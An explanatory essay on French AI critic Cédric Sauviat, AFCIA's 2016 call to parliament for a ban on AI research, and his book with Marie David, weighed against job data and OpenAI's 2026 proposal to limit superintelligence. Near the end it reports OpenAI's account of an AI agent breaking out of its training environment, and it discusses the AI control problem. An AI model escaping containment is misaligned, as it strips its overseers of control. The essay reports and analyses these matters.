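# Cédric Sauviat, founder of the French Association Against Artificial Intelligence

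## From engineer to president of an association against AI

Cédric Sauviat is a French engineer and business owner who campaigns against artificial intelligence. He became known as president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), the French Association Against Artificial Intelligence, which regards AI research as illegitimate and wants governments to ban it. He also wrote a book on the subject with Marie David, an engineer who sat on AFCIA's board. AFCIA's name differs by one word from that of the Association française pour l'intelligence artificielle (AfIA), a learned society that promotes the field.

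Sauviat graduated from École Polytechnique, the elite French engineering school, and runs a company, according to booksellers' description of Sauviat and David's *La nouvelle barbarie* ("The New Barbarism"). The description does not give the company's name or line of business. According to the same description, he had campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI and spoke about it regularly in the media. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) lists him only as an engineer in its record of a hearing he attended in November 2016. Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, were running an inquiry into AI for the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices.

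His engineering background matters because people in the field attributed public fear of AI to a lack of knowledge. Max Dauchet, who chaired a commission on research ethics in the digital sciences, told the two rapporteurs on the same day that a neural network's millions of parameters can frighten people, and that training people was therefore essential. The rapporteurs later proposed lessons in school, public information campaigns and educational television. These measures are better suited to opponents who do not know the technology than to two engineers.

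The French debate was still new at the time. In the first volume of their report, de Ganay and Gillot write that AI became central to it in January 2015, when 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter warning of AI's potential dangers. The rapporteurs found no serious argument behind the letter and thought it had strengthened irrational fears. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis studied the French national press, X and Facebook in France from 2012 to 2022 and found that digital companies and the government's account of AI strongly influenced the discussion, though there were some dissenting voices.

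The inquiry's own public hearing, on 19 January 2017, had a similar list of speakers. The programme listed public-affairs directors from Google France and Facebook, the head of a research centre that Microsoft shares with the state institute Inria, the minister for digital affairs and the president of AfIA. It did not list Sauviat or David, whom the rapporteurs had heard in a separate session on 24 November 2016.

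### The case AFCIA put to parliament

The record of that session is the fullest statement of AFCIA's beliefs. It doesn't include a founding date, a membership figure or an account of how Sauviat came to oppose AI. It presents nearly everything as the association's view, so readers cannot tell Sauviat's words from David's. It does include the motive for founding AFCIA. The association considered the anthropological and ethical side of AI fundamental and thought people seldom discussed it.

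AFCIA drew on Jacques Ellul, the French thinker who described modern technology as a system organised around ever better performance. The association concluded that such a system would eventually exclude human beings because they perform worse, even though technology was supposed to serve them. It also cited Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs, which places self-fulfilment and the recognition of one's peers above food and safety. In AFCIA's view, people replaced by machines gain leisure but lose the usefulness for which others valued them. It also argued that if assistants and robots supply everything a person needs, that person no longer needs other people and loses the habit of give and take.

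This argument relies heavily on the assumption that people find recognition through paid work. AFCIA called self-realisation through work in the service of others a fundamental right, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Declaration guarantees a right to work but does not describe work in those terms. Critics who think people can find esteem in families, clubs or the arts could agree that people need recognition and still reject AFCIA's conclusion.

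The harshest passage concerns researchers who describe AI as the next stage of natural evolution. AFCIA called this an ideology and, drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, compared it with Nazism and Stalinism. It argued that believers in each case claim to have found the direction of history (towards the superior race, the rule of the working class, or greater intelligence) and conclude that they must speed it up. Arendt had written that totalitarian regimes seek to make human beings superfluous, and AFCIA saw the same aim in AI. The association was comparing forms of explanation. Its argument has force against anyone who claims that evolution gives us a duty to advance AI, but it does not apply to a hospital that buys software to read scans and holds no theory of history.

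AFCIA based its other arguments on a forecast. The association defined intelligence as the product of computing power, whether in a brain or a microprocessor, and inferred that nothing prevents an artificial consciousness from emerging. It put the AI of 2016 at the level of a mouse and expected human-level AI by 2025 and a machine a thousand times more powerful than a human brain by 2030. It also assumed that all current AI research led towards such a "super-intelligence", whether or not researchers intended it.

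Four days later, Claude Berrou, an electronics researcher and member of the French Academy of Sciences, described the field differently to the rapporteurs, without mentioning AFCIA. He distinguished the intelligence of the senses, such as recognising a face or steering a car, from the creative intelligence that imagines and invents. He said more than 95% of the scientific community worked mainly on the senses. That undercuts the claim that the whole field was heading for super-intelligence. But Berrou thought a super-intelligent machine was possible. He expected that engineers could one day build the equivalent of three hundred billion neurons or more, compared with thirty billion in the human cortex, and he called that point the technological singularity.

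AFCIA complained that the French ignored the question of whether people could keep such a machine under control. It named the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia as someone who regularly told the media that there was no particular problem. It contrasted him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who wanted researchers to solve the control problem before building the machine. The association borrowed their comparison with nuclear weapons. The first bomb fell in 1945, but by AFCIA's chronology scientists discovered the effects on human tissue in the 1960s, the electromagnetic pulse in 1970 and the nuclear winter in 1980. AFCIA counted this as fifty years of learning, though its own dates span thirty-five. It said humanity could not risk learning so late with AI.

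AFCIA then disagreed with Bostrom and Russell, arguing that the control problem is insoluble by definition because nobody can give a system more and more autonomy and also keep it under control. This argument overlooks that autonomy comes in degrees, and an engineer can leave a machine free in some matters and restrict it in others. Whether such limits would hold for a machine far more intelligent than its makers is an open question that a definition cannot settle. AFCIA's stronger argument was that even a perfect technical solution would not stop malicious people from misusing AI, nor stop everyone else from willingly handing over their judgement, which the association called "practical alienation".

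Transhumanists propose merging people with machines so that machines do not dominate them. AFCIA considered this a form of suicide, because changing someone's intelligence changes their personality, and naive, because the artificial half would soon act independently. It also feared that enhancing only some people would end the unity of the human species and give racism an objective basis. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier had imagined an ethics under which humans and robots live in harmony. AFCIA replied that a human brain cannot work out what a mind a thousand times more intelligent would value. This reply weakens AFCIA's own prediction, because if nobody can foresee what such a mind would want, nobody can be sure that it would dominate. That leaves an argument from precaution, that people should not build something whose behavior they cannot predict.

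AFCIA rejected the usual reassurance that new jobs replace old ones. It said economists had drawn that rule from two thousand years of history in which nothing had competed with the human brain. It cited forecasts by Michael Osborne, Daniel Cohen and Nicolas Colin that robots would take 30% to 40% of jobs within twenty years, and it expected doctors and lawyers to suffer along with manual and clerical workers. It predicted a society in which a small class of owners stood above a population living on a universal minimum income. That population would have pastimes instead of work, and its schooling would be poor because few would have much reason to invest in educating people the economy did not need. AFCIA reported that Colin shared its worry about jobs but concluded that France should develop its digital economy faster, so that other countries did not destroy its jobs first.

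### What AFCIA asks for

AFCIA calls for an outright ban ("interdiction pure et simple", in the words of the record) on AI research. It also wants to prohibit the supply of AI systems, whether for money or free of charge. It argues that "it is enough to ban" AI for technical progress to come back under human control.

The association also set out steps on the way:

- Companies and laboratories would declare their AI research programmes, so that political authorities could inspect them as they inspect atomic activities.
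- States would agree a worldwide ban on intelligent weapons, drones among them, and grant immunity to conscientious objectors.
- The law would abolish intellectual property in AI algorithms.
- Regulators would limit computing power, for instance by forbidding anyone to run an AI more intelligent than a mouse.

The last of these is stricter than it sounds, because AFCIA believed that AI had already reached the level of a mouse, so the limit would have frozen the technology where it stood. The proposal on intellectual property is meant to make companies stop paying for results they cannot own. AFCIA recognised that many programs were already open to all and that the real advantage lay in knowing how to tune them, a skill that firms such as Google DeepMind kept to themselves. It wanted that work in the public domain too. The measure might well discourage investors, but it would also give the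 know-how to every government and group that wanted it, which is hard to reconcile with AFCIA's fear of misuse.

The association called for progressive, worldwide regulation of AI and said public opinion would have to push for it. It argued that a purely national movement would only weaken the French economy and do nothing to spread the argument elsewhere. It compared the race between states to the nuclear arms race of the Cold War and said military use was the main driver of AI research, citing the American defence research agency DARPA.

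AFCIA wanted a total ban on AI, though it admitted that there would always be good applications, above all in medicine, and left treatments that act only on the body to bioethics committees. It opposed on principle any use of AI to alter human cognition. It also objected to AI in diagnosis, arguing that a doctor can explain a decision, whereas the engineers who build a deep-learning system cannot trace the causes of its output. It added that people who believe the machine is more reliable will stop judging for themselves. Its final argument, which does not depend on super-intelligence, was that people can refuse to get into a self-driving car but cannot refuse an algorithm they never see, such as one that reads a customer's heartbeat and leads an insurer to turn down a contract days later. AFCIA concluded that society must therefore refuse on their behalf. The premise is sound, but it would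 equally support a duty to disclose such systems or a right to refuse them, and AFCIA did not explain why those would fail.

The description of *La nouvelle barbarie* is milder. There Sauviat campaigns "for the emergence of a debate", with no mention of a ban. The two aims are compatible if debate is a means to a ban, as AFCIA's 2016 plans suggest. The association wanted to launch a national campaign to give citizens a basis for reflection and break what it called the dominant talk of happy disruption. It hoped to make young people doubt the appeal of AI, and to translate its arguments into English, Chinese and German for a worldwide network. It also meant to build a "reasoned and non-violent" centre of opposition, because it expected opposition to AI to turn violent sooner or later and wanted to offer an alternative beforehand.

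Other people in the inquiry expressed views that weigh against a ban, though they were not replying to AFCIA. Dauchet wanted society to manage digital risks as industry manages its own hazards, with reasonable safeguards and without fantasy, and he warned against paralysis by fear. He said that after a badly prepared public debate on nanotechnology, France's share of the world's scientific papers on the subject fell from 6% in 2007 to 4% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 47% in eight years. These figures are weaker evidence than he suggested, because growth on China's scale reduces every other country's share regardless of public opinion there. De Ganay and Gillot's first proposal was to avoid overly heavy legal constraints on AI research, and their fifteenth was to be vigilant about alarmist uses of the concept of AI. They accepted, however, that the singularity might be a long-term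 risk. Like AFCIA, they thought any rules should preferably be European or international.

In 2016 AFCIA described itself as the only association to identify AI as the heart of the problem. In 2025 Hiatus, a coalition of French civil-society organisations, put AI in the title of its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* ("AI against human, social and environmental rights"). The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the English text as *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), timed for the AI summit that France held on 10 and 11 February. Hiatus intends to resist the "massive and widespread deployment" of AI, and objects to the human and environmental harm it causes and to the tech industry's hold on public policy. A German news report, heise online's *France*, quotes the coalition's demand for democratic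 control and "a drastic limitation of [AI's] use". Both groups reject the idea that society must simply adapt, but AFCIA's demand goes further because it would stop research as well as use. AFCIA's case before parliament had no environmental argument, whereas Hiatus holds that AI is already speeding up ecological catastrophe.

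## The book written with Marie David

Sauviat wrote *La nouvelle barbarie* with Marie David, who has led several teams working on AI and big data in banking and insurance. David brought experience of how companies use AI, and Sauviat brought several years of public campaigning. They had the same engineering education and also worked together at AFCIA, where David sat on the board.

Banks and insurers use data to decide whom to accept and what to charge, so engineers in those industries can see what happens when companies judge people by a score. AFCIA's example of the insurer and the customer's heartbeat came from David's field.

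### The argument of the book

According to the booksellers' description, the book starts from everyday software such as geolocation, automatic email replies and personalised purchase suggestions. Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and other digital giants present the spread of such software as good for everyone. Sauviat and David answer that AI is unlike other technologies because it contains a philosophy of life and of the human being that they find disturbing. A lorry can replace a porter's strength without implying anything about what a porter is, but on their view a machine that replaces someone's judgement implies something about what judgement is.

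The philosophy Sauviat and David have in mind is that humans and machines are equivalent. If a machine's output counts as thinking just as a person's does, one can imagine a "thought without a subject", a thought that nobody has or experiences. Sauviat and David hold that this idea denies subjectivity, the fact that a thought means something to someone.

David and Sauviat then argue that AI, by imitating people, challenges them in justice, medicine and the organisation of work. They write that people risk becoming passive, while their relations with one another break down and democracy loses its foundations. In return, they say, people get new services, which mainly enrich Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

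Sauviat and David concede that the services are efficient and sometimes useful, and that machines sometimes surpass people. Better AI would therefore not refute their case. If anything, a machine that gave better verdicts than a judge would make their worry more pressing, because courts would have a stronger reason to use it.

In the description, the word "barbarism" appears only in the book's title and is not defined. The harms listed suggest that the authors mean the loss of what makes a society civilised, such as people judging for themselves and dealing with each other directly. This barbarism would be new because it arrives through convenient services, without violence.

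Automatic email replies, one of the book's everyday cases, show how the steps fit together. Suppose a woman writes to a friend that her father is ill. The friend's software suggests "So sorry to hear that, thinking of you", and the friend presses a button to send it. The woman reads that someone is thinking of her, but the software that composed the message was not thinking of anyone, and the friend may have given it only a second. This is roughly what a thought without a subject would look like. The friend has become more passive, and if the woman's software answers in turn, the two have exchanged messages with very little contact. The company that runs the email service keeps both as customers.

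A defender of the software could reply that people have long sent printed sympathy cards, and that choosing a message is still a human act. That answer is fair when the friend reads the suggestion and means it, but weaker when the software sends replies by itself, because then nobody has chosen the message. The example supports a worry about how much people delegate to software, which is narrower than the book's claim about AI as a whole.

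### Does using AI mean accepting the equivalence?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from using a machine to believing that it is equivalent to a person, since two things can give the same result and still differ in every other way. People use calculators without concluding that a calculator understands arithmetic. A hospital that uses software to read scans needs to believe only that the software finds tumours reliably.

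Sauviat and David's position is stronger where the result is only part of what people want. A defendant has a right to a correct verdict, and many people would say also to a hearing before someone who can understand a plea and answer for the decision. A court that replaced its judges with software would in practice be treating judgement as nothing more than producing verdicts, whatever its officials believed. The book's argument therefore applies much better to justice than to reading scans. Medicine includes both kinds of task, since doctors also have to tell patients bad news.

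The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem gave another account of where the equivalence comes from. La Vie des idées (2025), a French online journal, reports that he thought scientists could legitimately use models that compare brains and machines, but that such metaphors, including "artificial intelligence", became ideological propaganda when they passed into advertising. If he is right, the philosophy that worries Sauviat and David is real, but it lies in how companies talk about the technology, so people could reject that talk and still use the software.

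The same article draws on Canguilhem and on Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, to argue that the public debate frames the problem badly. It accepts that digital innovations carry risks but denies that an algorithmic consciousness or a digital mind is coming. On this view, a "thought without a subject" is not a thought. Sauviat and David can accept that, because they claim only that AI allows people to *imagine* such a thing, and a false belief about machines can still change how institutions treat people.

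However, the phrase fits badly with AFCIA's earlier view that an artificial consciousness could emerge. A conscious machine would be a subject, so its thoughts would belong to someone, and the objection would have to change. Sauviat and David could say that machines have no subject now but might later, but these are separate dangers and need separate arguments.

Even if thought without a subject were possible, it would not follow that human thought lacks one, just as the fact that aircraft fly without feathers does not show that birds have none. The denial of subjectivity that Sauviat and David fear is better understood as a practical matter. An employer or court that can get the same output from something that experiences nothing has less reason to care about the experience of the people it deals with.

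### AI itself or the people who deploy it

The book objects to the philosophy AI carries and to the GAFA taking most of the gains. These complaints call for different remedies. If the main harm is that a few companies grow rich at society's expense, governments could tax them, break them up or build public services to compete with them. These measures wouldn't help if the main harm is that people hand their judgement to machines, because a publicly owned system could make them just as passive.

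Canguilhem's remarks count against the first complaint. He thought talk of intelligent machines served to conceal "the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine". A sentence such as "AI destroys human relations" has a similar effect, since it leaves out the manager who bought the system and the official who approved it. Sauviat and David partly avoid this criticism because they name the companies that profit. But banks and insurers also decide how to use AI, as David's own career shows, and the GAFA play only a small part in those decisions.

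Calling AI a neutral tool would be too simple. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a three-way discussion led by the work of the philosopher Anne Alombert, begins with the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg's saying that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. Its introduction adds that AI brings psychological, social and anthropological changes as well as risks and opportunities. That leaves room for a moderate version of Sauviat and David's claim, in which a technology makes some uses easier and more tempting while people remain responsible for what they do with it. For example, software that answers emails makes it easier not to write them, whoever owns the software. This version gives reasons to restrict particular uses, but not to reject the technology outright.

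### The evidence on young people's jobs

French data allow a partial check on the claim about work. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France blog post dated 8 October 2026, the economists Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more sharply in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. In the most exposed occupations, the fall was 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 for people aged 21 to 29, according to *Eric Boisson président du groupe Zol* (2026), an interview in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

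The 28.3% is the total fall in hiring in the most exposed occupations, some of which would probably have happened without AI. A better measure of AI's effect is how much further hiring fell there than in comparable occupations with little exposure. Even that difference could have other causes, if the exposed occupations were also more sensitive to the economy.

The study also found that contract terminations fell, and that total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Hiring can fall without a loss of jobs if fewer people leave. A company that loses ten employees a year must hire ten to stay the same size. If only six leave, it can stay the same size by hiring six, which is 40% fewer.

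This is little comfort to someone looking for a first permanent job, because there are still fewer openings. The study also compares hires between occupations, but total employment between firms. A firm could hire fewer young accountants and more staff elsewhere without its total employment changing. The study supports the view that AI may already be making it harder for young people to start work, but it does not show that AI is reducing employment overall.

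The DG Trésor, the economic policy department of the French finance ministry, similarly finds that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few companies have adopted it widely. The department also reports that young people's entry into work seems to be slowing. The first layoffs that employers attributed to AI were concentrated in the most exposed sectors, including finance, where David worked, but employers sometimes used AI as a pretext.

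The department also notes that new jobs made up for the lost ones in earlier technological revolutions, and it recommends public support for retraining. AFCIA had already rejected that precedent in 2016. The evidence is too recent to settle the question.

Employers also have some choice about how to respond. Éric Boisson, who heads a group that helps companies adopt digital technology, told *Le Monde Informatique* that AI's speed at repetitive work appeals strongly to company directors. Yet he does not find it credible, for now, that AI will eliminate a large share of entry-level jobs, and he predicts that companies that stop hiring young people will be out of business in ten or fifteen years. This is one businessman's opinion, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that trains no beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff. Hiring numbers also don't measure whether people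 who keep their jobs become passive, which is closer to what Sauviat and David fear.

### Is AI inevitable?

Sauviat and David also deny that AI is an irrevocable "direction of history". This claim is independent of the others, because whether people welcome or fear AI doesn't determine whether they think it is inevitable.

Their claim is hard to dispute as a statement about history. People decide to fund research, build data centres and buy software, and they can decide not to. In practice, though, a company or country that stops alone may fall behind the rest.

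A recent proposal from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates both points. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to OpenAI's account, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment used for its training. A leading developer can therefore stop, at least for a while. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants rules that bind its rivals too.

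Under the proposal, shared limits on AI's capability relative to people would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI veut freiner la course à la superintelligence artificielle* (2026), published on 2 December, explains part of OpenAI's reasoning. Its leaders think that even an AI whose goals match human goals could become hard to supervise if its workings far exceeded human understanding. AFCIA had a similar worry in 2016. OpenAI responds by making further progress conditional, while continuing its research for the sake of science, medicine and the economy. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, proposes a different condition, a compulsory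 delay before laboratories use their most advanced models to design the next ones.

OpenAI proposes conditional limits, under which a laboratory that proves its safeguards work may go on to the next threshold. Sauviat and David reject AI itself, and would object even to a perfectly safe machine that replaced judges, because of what the replacement implies about people. They also object to automatic email replies and purchase suggestions, which OpenAI's limits would not cover because they are far below any threshold for superintelligence.

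OpenAI's preferred measure of progress, perplexity, raises the book's objection to equivalence again. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity is low when it assigns high probabilities to the words that actually follow. A model that always gave the correct word one chance in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ", borrowing the name of a test for people. Sauviat and David could see this as an example of the equivalence they object to. But two things can be compared on one scale without being alike, as a crane and a weightlifter can be compared by how many kilograms they lift. A limit defined relative to people also needs some comparison of this kind.

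Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, specify who would check compliance or establish what happens if a laboratory breaks the rules. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, argues in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it amounts to saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a laboratory that could not demonstrate its safeguards. But the principle will not restrain any laboratory until someone sets a threshold and enforces it.

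*À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, by the French critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, argues that constant talk of AI's costs and benefits, and of how to regulate or adapt to it, serves to impose the technology on people's minds as an irreversible fact. It also mocks adding words such as "green", "inclusive" and "ethical" to make AI acceptable. Pièces et main d'œuvre share Sauviat and David's refusal to treat AI as inevitable. But their argument raises a difficulty for Sauviat, who campaigns for a debate on AI's consequences, because a debate about how to use AI tends to assume that people will use it. He can avoid this difficulty only if the debate includes the option of refusing AI altogether.
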